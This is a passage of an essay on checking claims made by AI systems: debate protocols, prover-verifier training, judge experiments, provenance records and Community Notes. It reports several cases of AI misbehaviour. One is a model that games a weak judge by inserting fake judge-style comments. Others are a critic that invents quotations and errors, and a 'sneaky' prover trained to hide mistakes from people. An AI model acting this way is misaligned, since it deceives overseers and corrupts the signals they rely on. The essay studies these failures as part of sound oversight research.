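- One machine supplies a certificate *x*, and the claim is true if ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), that is, if some *x* satisfies the judge. With the factors of 8,051, *x* was the pair 83 and 97.
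- A second machine replies with *y*, and the claim is true if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), that is, if some *x* satisfies the judge whatever the reply.
- The machines keep alternating, which adds another "there is" or "for every" at each turn.

Every problem in PSPACE can take this last form with a polynomial number of turns, so a polynomial-time judge can decide all of them by watching a debate. The theorem assumes that both machines always find the best possible statement, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misjudges the final question. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. For human judges, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where the claim holds.

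A single prover can also convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but Shamir's method for doing this turns the whole problem into algebra. With a second machine, a debate can instead end with any question the judge can answer, such as whether one machine's interpretation of a sentence in a contract is correct. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some single-prover methods to calculations that consult an outside source, which could be a person's judgement.

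### When neither machine can find the flaw

In the dispute about 1,024 numbers, the challenger could always work out which subtotal was wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a harder case in 2020, when they had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The person defending the wrong answer could make a long, complicated argument, and the opponent could not give a short rebuttal even when it was clear that something had to be wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

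A similar problem can arise with prime numbers. Quick tests can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. Both machines know from such a test that it is not prime, but neither knows its factors. A dishonest machine can still argue that the number is prime. It divides all the possible factors up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to factor the number, which may be beyond any existing computer. If it guesses, it will be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and the judge will see a challenger that failed to find a mistake. (This judge could run the quick test too, but most subjects have no such test.)

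Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest machine can win with a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. The machines must write out a complete argument that a person could judge step by step, although the judge examines only a few of the steps. This requirement would defeat the claim about the prime, because the dishonest machine could never write out all the divisions, but it would also exclude an honest machine whose reasons are too long to write out. Machines can now write very long arguments, such as the 17-million-line Riemann proof, so the requirement may exclude less than it once did.

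*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the challenger does not have to find the flaw. The first machine, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims as before, but the challenger only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose an estimate to dispute, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that claim next.

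With the 600-digit number, the challenger could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent with one range containing a factor, so the challenger can still maintain that the number is not prime. The dishonest prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest challenger can win such debates on average, using about as much computation as the prover.

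The same tactic can defeat an honest prover. Suppose the number really is prime, so all 1,000 claims are true. The challenger again puts each at 99.9%, and the prover has to show that it should be 100%, a difference too small to detect easily. So the proof that an honest prover can win covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts barely change the conclusion. The case for a computer program can be stable if many overlapping tests support it. An argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right is not stable, and most long mathematical proofs are like that. Mathematicians can check those with proof assistants, but a long argument in medicine or engineering may have no such alternative.

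An error can survive even in a theorem about checking. The first version of this work defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors on the corrected paper.

### Training machines to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a machine to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that it would accept. They repeated the cycle so that the verifier kept learning from the newest misleading solutions.

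As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore produces clearer explanations and, as a by-product, a model that is good at hiding mistakes from people.

A model trained to satisfy a weak checker gives clearer answers but solves fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. In the experiments, this made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, though nobody has yet measured how much it helps human readers. The translator may also write a different argument from the one it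 received, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

### Judges who lacked information

In the first experiments on debate, Irving and colleagues hid most of the image from the judge, a classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after reading a debate, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, which supports the idea that the truth is easier to defend.

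*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on more kinds of task, with weaker language models as the judges. In consultancy, one machine argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. Debate worked better than consultancy on every task. When the judge could not see the text, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything.

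These judges mostly lacked knowledge. They would have understood the story if they had seen it, so a debater could help them by quoting the right line. An expert checking a machine that outperforms every expert may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell what follows from it. A quotation doesn't help with that, so experiments in which the judge sees everything are more relevant to the oracle problem.

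### Judges who could see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges a programming problem or logic puzzle and a stronger model's solution. In a debate, the judge also heard from a critic that was free to agree or disagree with the solution. In three of the five pairs of models tested, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher out of 100 with a critic than when they heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

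In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. A useful criticism might be an input on which the program would fail, in effect a certificate of the error that the judge could work through. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking once they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by one of these judges and found that it had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing in any pair. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions, a better critic and a judge who checks, make sense, and people can test for both before relying on a debate.

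Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (or questioned a single copy), and chose again:

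| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One machine arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each judge deciding alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but guessing would have been right half the time. The percentages in the second row imply about 92 judges and a margin of error of about ten points either way, so these judges may have done no better than guessing. In the story experiments, a debater could quote the decisive line from a hidden text, but there was no such text here.

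The results were inconsistent when weaker language models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

People can also respond to how a machine argues rather than what it says. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. This probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict. Still, training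 a machine to win debates would also favour the tricks that work.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders. If that advantage keeps shrinking as machines become more persuasive, winning a debate will be weaker evidence that the winner is right.

Machines might do better if they helped the judge instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two machines that disagree work together to find a simpler question that their disagreement depends on and whose answer the judge can verify. This improved accuracy by 12.9% on average and worked particularly well when the judge was much weaker than the machines. But it requires both machines to cooperate honestly, and debate is meant to work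 without that.

### Training machines to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a smaller, weaker model acting as judge accepted its answer. The model soon learned to cheat by inserting comments written to look like the judge's. Nearly a third of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose.

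With a critic that earned reward for persuading the judge to reject an answer, this cheating did not take hold. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak. In a subject where nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training in time.

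The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the first model reply partly made up for the weaker judge. The researchers think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested only mathematics problems with known answers, where a false criticism is easier to expose than in a dispute about history or policy.

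### Which claims a debate can settle

A debate has to end with a question that the judge can answer, so it is most promising for claims that people could check piece by piece if they had enough time, such as claims about a long calculation, a computer program or the analysis behind a scientific paper. The challenger saves the judge most of the work by identifying the piece in dispute. Debate would only add work for claims that anyone can check with a single multiplication.

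Debate is less useful for predictions. Two machines could argue about whether a nuclear-waste canister will last 100,000 years until they reached a question a laboratory could answer, such as how fast sulphide moves through clay. That could expose a bad argument for the canister, but a design that survived the debate might still fail for a reason neither machine had raised. The machines could also agree on every observable fact about the patient who died and still disagree about whether a different drug would have saved him or her, leaving the judge no further fact to check.

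The challenger also must be able to find the flaw. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they may miss the same flaws, and the judge will hear no objection. The lack of an objection is reassuring only if the challenger has often found similar flaws before. People can measure this by planting errors in arguments and counting how many the challenger finds, as the *BMJ* did with its referees.

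### Letting many people judge

A private exchange between a person and a machine gives other people little reason to believe the result, because someone who reads the transcript of an interactive proof can't tell whether the machine knew the questions in advance. Using a public source of chance to pick the questions could solve this. For example, the machine's owner could publish a claim on Friday and let Saturday's lottery numbers determine which values to test. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and see that the machine couldn't have prepared for those values.

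Readers of a debate have to wonder whether the challenger tested the claim thoroughly enough, especially if one company supplied both machines. The organisers could let anyone challenge the claim, including rival companies, universities and people working without AI. Requiring a small deposit, which challengers would lose if their objection failed, might keep machine-generated objections from swamping the judges. Different challengers could attack different parts of the argument, and the claim would have to survive all of their objections.

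Many judges can be more accurate than one if they make different mistakes. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But on a question that misleads most people, so that each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 will be right only about 2% of the time. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that adding judges can amplify a shared bias in this way.

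Language models used together as a jury often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors correlated at about 0.7 between copies of some models and above 0.9 between copies of others. By a standard formula, a jury with a correlation of 0.7 is worth no more than 1.4 independent judges (1/0.7), however many copies it includes. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent.

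Judges should probably vote before they talk to each other. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, discussing a debate in groups did not make people more accurate (63% before, 62% after). More confident judges were more often right, though. Judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, but the most confident 28% were right 75% of the time. A public procedure could therefore publish the spread of votes and confidence with the verdict, so that readers could tell a clear result from a narrow one.

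The organisers could also send each final question to people who know how to answer it. A dispute about a clinical trial might end in a question about statistics, another about surgery and a third about whether a hospital kept a certain record. No judge would need to understand the whole trial. Most of the 99 people who wrote the physics paper Hardwig discusses did not understand every part of it either. But someone would still have to confirm that the answers together support the original claim.

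## What shared records would let a community check machine claims?

People can divide up the work of checking a claim only if they can see what it depends on. Suppose an AI agent analyses hospital data and reports that a drug shortens patients' stays. A statistician could check the calculation, a doctor could judge whether the patients were comparable, and a hospital clerk could confirm that the records are real, but none of them could do this from the conclusion alone. Several proposals would have machines, or the people who use them, keep records that outsiders can inspect.

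### Tracing a claim to its sources

A provenance record links a claim to the sources, data and code behind it. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research group Forethought, describes software that would split a document into separate claims and trace each one through its citations to the original evidence. A public database would hold the results, and readers could endorse or dispute individual links. For the drug claim, the record would include the hospitals' data, the rules for excluding patients and the script that calculated the averages.

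Small omissions can make such a record misleading. In version 2 of the programming language Python, dividing 7 by 2 gives 3, because the program drops the remainder. In version 3 it gives 3.5. A reviewer who ran the agent's script in the wrong version could get a different average stay from the same data. Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, uses this change in Python to show that reviewers need to know the whole software environment. He lists five characteristics that affect how easily outsiders can review a piece of software:

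- Breadth: a script for one study is easier to review than a general tool with thousands of uses.
- Maturity: experimental software changes quickly, and its documentation is often out of date.
- Users' control: people can inspect and adapt some programs, while a proprietary program may show them only its outputs.
- Transparency: a word processor shows at once what each keystroke did, but users can't easily tell whether a complex simulation is right.
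- Dependencies: a program may rely on hundreds of others, and each can introduce errors.

Hinsen thinks referees could review a study's own scripts along with the paper, though he found only a few specialised journals where they do. A dedicated institution could audit mature tools with many users, but no scientific institution currently considers this its job. The specialised tools in between are the hardest to review, because they are too large for a referee and have too few users to justify an expensive audit.

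Large language models do badly on most of these criteria. They are general-purpose and extremely opaque, and the leading ones are proprietary and change every few months. But a script a model writes for one analysis may be short, and it runs without the model. Reviewers can check it as they would check a person's script, so researchers who want others to check their results should ask a model for a script instead of a number.

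Readers can use a provenance record to find a citation that does not support its claim, or a script that leaves out patients whose data weaken the result, but not to confirm that hospitals recorded patients' stays correctly. For the Surgisphere study, the record would have led to a database that no outsider could open, which would at least have warned readers sooner.

There is little evidence yet about how well automated tracing would work. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that models' errors could accumulate along a chain of citations. If a model follows each link correctly 95% of the time, it will follow all five links in a chain correctly only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

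### Marking what a machine wrote

The mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried a simpler kind of record in a geometry paper. *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) uses coloured markings to show which passages a person wrote and which came from a model, and it links to examples of his conversations with the models.

The paper studies a quantity that depends on a list of whole numbers with a fixed total. The main theorem is that the quantity is largest when the numbers are as equal as possible. In the simplest case, with six numbers adding up to 3, the quantity is 3! divided by the product of the numbers' factorials. The list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6, while 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1.

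GPT-5 found the proof of the main theorem, but its accompanying remarks contained a wrong formula for this simplest case. The wrong formula also gives 6 for the first list but gives 0.4 for the second, so a reader who tried only the first list would have missed the mistake. Schmitt found it with help from another model, Claude, rather than through the markings. The markings can still help readers decide where to look for errors typical of models, such as invented references.

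Readers depend on the author to mark passages honestly, and the boundary between human and machine writing is often unclear. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* asks how to classify text when a person writes the prompt and then selects and corrects the output. It also argues, without measurements, that labelling every paragraph takes too long to be practical once AI is an everyday tool. Schmitt has published a template that reduces the work, but one paper can't show whether such labels help readers find more mistakes.

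Schmitt's paper also marks the results that Lean has checked, which seems more useful. Lean checked the part of the argument about lists of numbers, but not the human-written proof that connects that part to the geometry. A reader can therefore see what still needs checking, and can run Lean on the rest instead of relying on the author's word.

### Counting the failed attempts

Schmitt also reports how other models did on the problem. Some proved only the simplest case, some claimed false counterexamples, and at least one cited a paper that does not exist. Several runs of GPT-5 and related models found essentially the same proof, but the one run of the newer GPT-5.1 failed. Anyone thinking of using these models for similar problems learns more from all these results than from the successful proof alone.

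Failed attempts do not make a proof that Lean has accepted any less valid, but they matter much more for statistical claims. Suppose the drug has no effect, and the agent compares hospital stays in 40 separate groups of patients using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Readers need to know about all 40 comparisons to see why they should demand stronger evidence, such as a result that chance would produce only once in 800 comparisons (5% divided by 40).

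A full disclosure would name the model and its version, give the prompts and the computing cost, and report every run. If the developer still offered that version, other researchers could repeat some of the runs and check whether the model succeeds as often as its users reported. They would still have to trust that no runs had been left out. Companies may withhold even basic details. OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts when it released its 722 manuscripts, despite its advisers' recommendations.

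In medicine, researchers register a trial and its main outcome before it begins, which makes failures harder to hide. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments to prevent heart disease. A significant benefit was reported in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on researchers being free to choose what to report.

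An AI company could similarly publish a list of problems before running its model on them. The company could still try the problems in secret first, so an outside auditor would need access to its computing logs to rule that out.

### Records of who has been right

Forethought also proposes reliability records for people and organisations that make public claims. Software would collect a source's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the source did. Anyone could look up the resulting scores by topic and examine the judgements behind them.

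Such a record could reveal that a company regularly exaggerates what its models can do, even if each exaggeration seemed minor at the time. Forethought estimates that assessing one source would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how thorough the assessment is. That would be cheap for a record that thousands of people use. Early prototypes exist, but there is no evidence that these records improve anyone's judgement.

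Users would have to trust the scoring model, including how it interprets vague statements and chooses sources in disputed fields. Sources could also improve their scores by making only safe claims or deleting old ones. Forethought suggests tracking deletions and recording how interesting a source's claims are, but it is much harder to agree on what is interesting than on what is true.

Like any track record, a reliability record would cover only claims that someone has been able to check. It would also have to identify the model version behind each claim, because it might otherwise combine claims from several models released under one name.

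### Signed audit trails

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose identifying the version through credentials that AI agents would carry. The credentials would state who owns the agent, which model it runs on and what data the developers mainly used to train that model. Agents would also sign their work with a digital signature, a code that a program computes from the text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the text, and the check fails if even one word has changed.

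When one agent asked another for information, both would record the exchange in a standard log that nobody could alter. An agent could also be asked for an audit trail listing the tools it used, how it chose and weighted its evidence, and what would make it withdraw its conclusion. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs and publish its reasoning. Users and human auditors could inspect all of this.

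Signed logs would be especially useful against false agreement. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news, which other agents then repeat. A reader who found 20 such reports might take them for 20 independent sources. With signed logs, the reader could trace them all to one post.

A signature shows who made a statement but doesn't establish that it is true, and an audit trail is useful only if it describes how the agent reached its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models' explanations are often rationalisations after the fact. They hope that research into how neural networks work internally will eventually let auditors compare a model's explanation with its computation. They also warn that governments or companies could use identity records for surveillance, and that people may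 ignore a detailed explanation or trust an answer more just because it has one.

Institutional proposals include public maximum error rates that an agent must meet before people use it unsupervised in fields like medicine, public logs of corrections, and protected collections of knowledge that people have vetted. If machines come to know more than people in some field, another proposal is to judge the process instead of the output, by asking whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability is the most promising of these criteria, since false reasoning can easily be plausible and consistent. Nobody has yet shown that the whole system would work.

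### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes lets the public check posts on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and these ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The notes, the ratings and the scoring program are public, so outsiders can recalculate the results.

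The program does not simply count votes. It fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater effect + note effect + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater effect is high for people who find most notes helpful. The product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note effect is what remains after the program adjusts for both, and a note appears publicly only if this effect is high enough. The program has no data on raters' politics. It estimates their viewpoints from who agrees with whom, and on X these viewpoints closely match left and right.

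Suppose 16 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and four right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean is 0.3, all the rater effects are zero, and a note needs an effect of at least 0.4 to appear:

| | Helpful to left | Helpful to right | Share of all votes | Note viewpoint | Note effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

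For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, which is how they voted. Note A wins more votes, but the program attributes much of its support to the raters' politics. Only note B appears. (The real program also pulls every note effect towards zero, most strongly when there are few ratings, so a note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance.)

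The Community Notes rating system is good at stopping one side from outvoting the other. It can also catch factual errors when raters follow a note's link and find that the source does not support it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. On that topic, raters could often compare a note with published medical evidence.

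### Notes written by machines

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers that September, and it labels their notes as machine-written.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker of MIT ran their own AI writer for three months and compared the 1,614 notes it wrote with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI's notes became public (13% against 18%), but the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

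Raters more often credited the machine's notes than human-written ones with good sources and neutral language. They also more often called the machine's notes unnecessary, in many cases because the model had corrected a joke. When raters criticised a note, they marked it as incorrect about equally often whether a machine or a person had written it (24% and 23%). The machine's notes drew less criticism overall, so raters may have thought them more accurate too, but the clearest advantages were in sourcing and tone.

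AI-written notes have since grown quickly in number. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that became public, while using only 22% of the ratings. The total number of notes becoming public each day, human and AI combined, rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

Among posts with a public note, 42% had no human-written proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the machine's note and felt no need to write another. It could also be that no volunteer would have written about those posts, in which case machines are usefully covering posts that people would have missed. Or people may be losing interest in writing notes, which would be worrying because the system depends on volunteers who know enough to disagree with the machine's notes.

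### When the raters cannot check

The AI writer's developers trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful and another to reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. A third program deletes published notes whose early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but it also selects for notes that raters approve of, and their approval depends partly on how a note sounds.

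Suppose a note has a 50% chance of being true, and raters who can check it approve 90% of true notes and 20% of false ones. If two of them independently approve the note, the chance that it is true rises to about 95%. Now suppose the raters can't check the note and judge it by tone and apparent sourcing, so they approve 80% of true notes and 75% of false ones. Ten independent approvals then raise the chance only to about 66%. If the writer learns to make its false notes more appealing, so that raters approve 79% of them, ten approvals raise the chance only to about 53%.

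Requiring support from both left and right reduces errors that come from political loyalty. But people on both sides may be equally unable to tell whether a lemma in a long proof is correct, in which case their agreement would show only that the claim didn't offend either side.

Journals could adapt the formula by replacing political viewpoints with schools of thought within a field. A paper would then need support from referees who usually disagree about methods, which might stop a dominant school from approving its own work too easily. But most referees assess only a few papers a year, too few to estimate their viewpoints well. The method would also still need referees who could understand the paper.

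Agreement among experts has limits too. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* points out that experts sometimes accept a consensus for practical reasons while keeping their doubts. It also describes a circular problem in building an AI to detect misinformation. The builder can't know that the claims the AI flags are false without knowing that the process for selecting them is reliable, and can't know that the process is reliable without knowing that the claims are false. People can escape this circle if they have independent access to the answers, as they do once a forecast's date has passed, but not by adding more raters who lack that access.

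### Who should count as a peer?

In the early 1990s the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued that scientists should not be the only judges of research when facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, the stakes are high and decisions are urgent. They proposed an "extended peer community" that would include experts from other disciplines and people affected by the decision. These people could question how scientists had defined a problem and contribute facts of their own.

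The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case that shows why this can help. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last about three weeks. But their figures came from lowland soils, and the caesium stayed available to plants for much longer in the acid soil of the hills. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would not thrive in the small pens the scientists were using for an experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment.

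In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued more narrowly that the farmers deserved a hearing on technical questions because long experience had made them experts on hill sheep, even without certificates. Having a stake in a decision gives people a right to help make it, but does not give them knowledge of caesium. Other critics worry that an extended community would be easy to capture. A tobacco company, for example, has a stake in research on smoking and can afford to send more representatives than its customers can.

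Collins and Evans seem right about technical questions, and provenance records would make their distinction easier to apply. If a record divides a claim into links, the peers for each link are the people who could show that the link is wrong. For the drug claim, a nurse may know that the hospital started sending patients home earlier that year for reasons unrelated to the drug. A statistician checking the script, however carefully, would probably not know this. Patients may also object that a shorter stay is no benefit if they then need weeks of care at home. That objection concerns what the study should have measured.

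Most people will never examine any of the links. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that they rely on journalists, campaign groups and other intermediaries to pass on what experts find, and that many intermediaries who challenge one another protect the public better than a central AI system would. The paper mostly assumes, rather than shows, that specialisation tends to produce good intermediaries, but competition at least gives them a reason to expose each other's mistakes.

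Adding peers helps less if they all use the same tools, as when referees consult the same few language models. Hinsen warns that when a whole research community adopts one software package, nobody is left to criticise it from outside.
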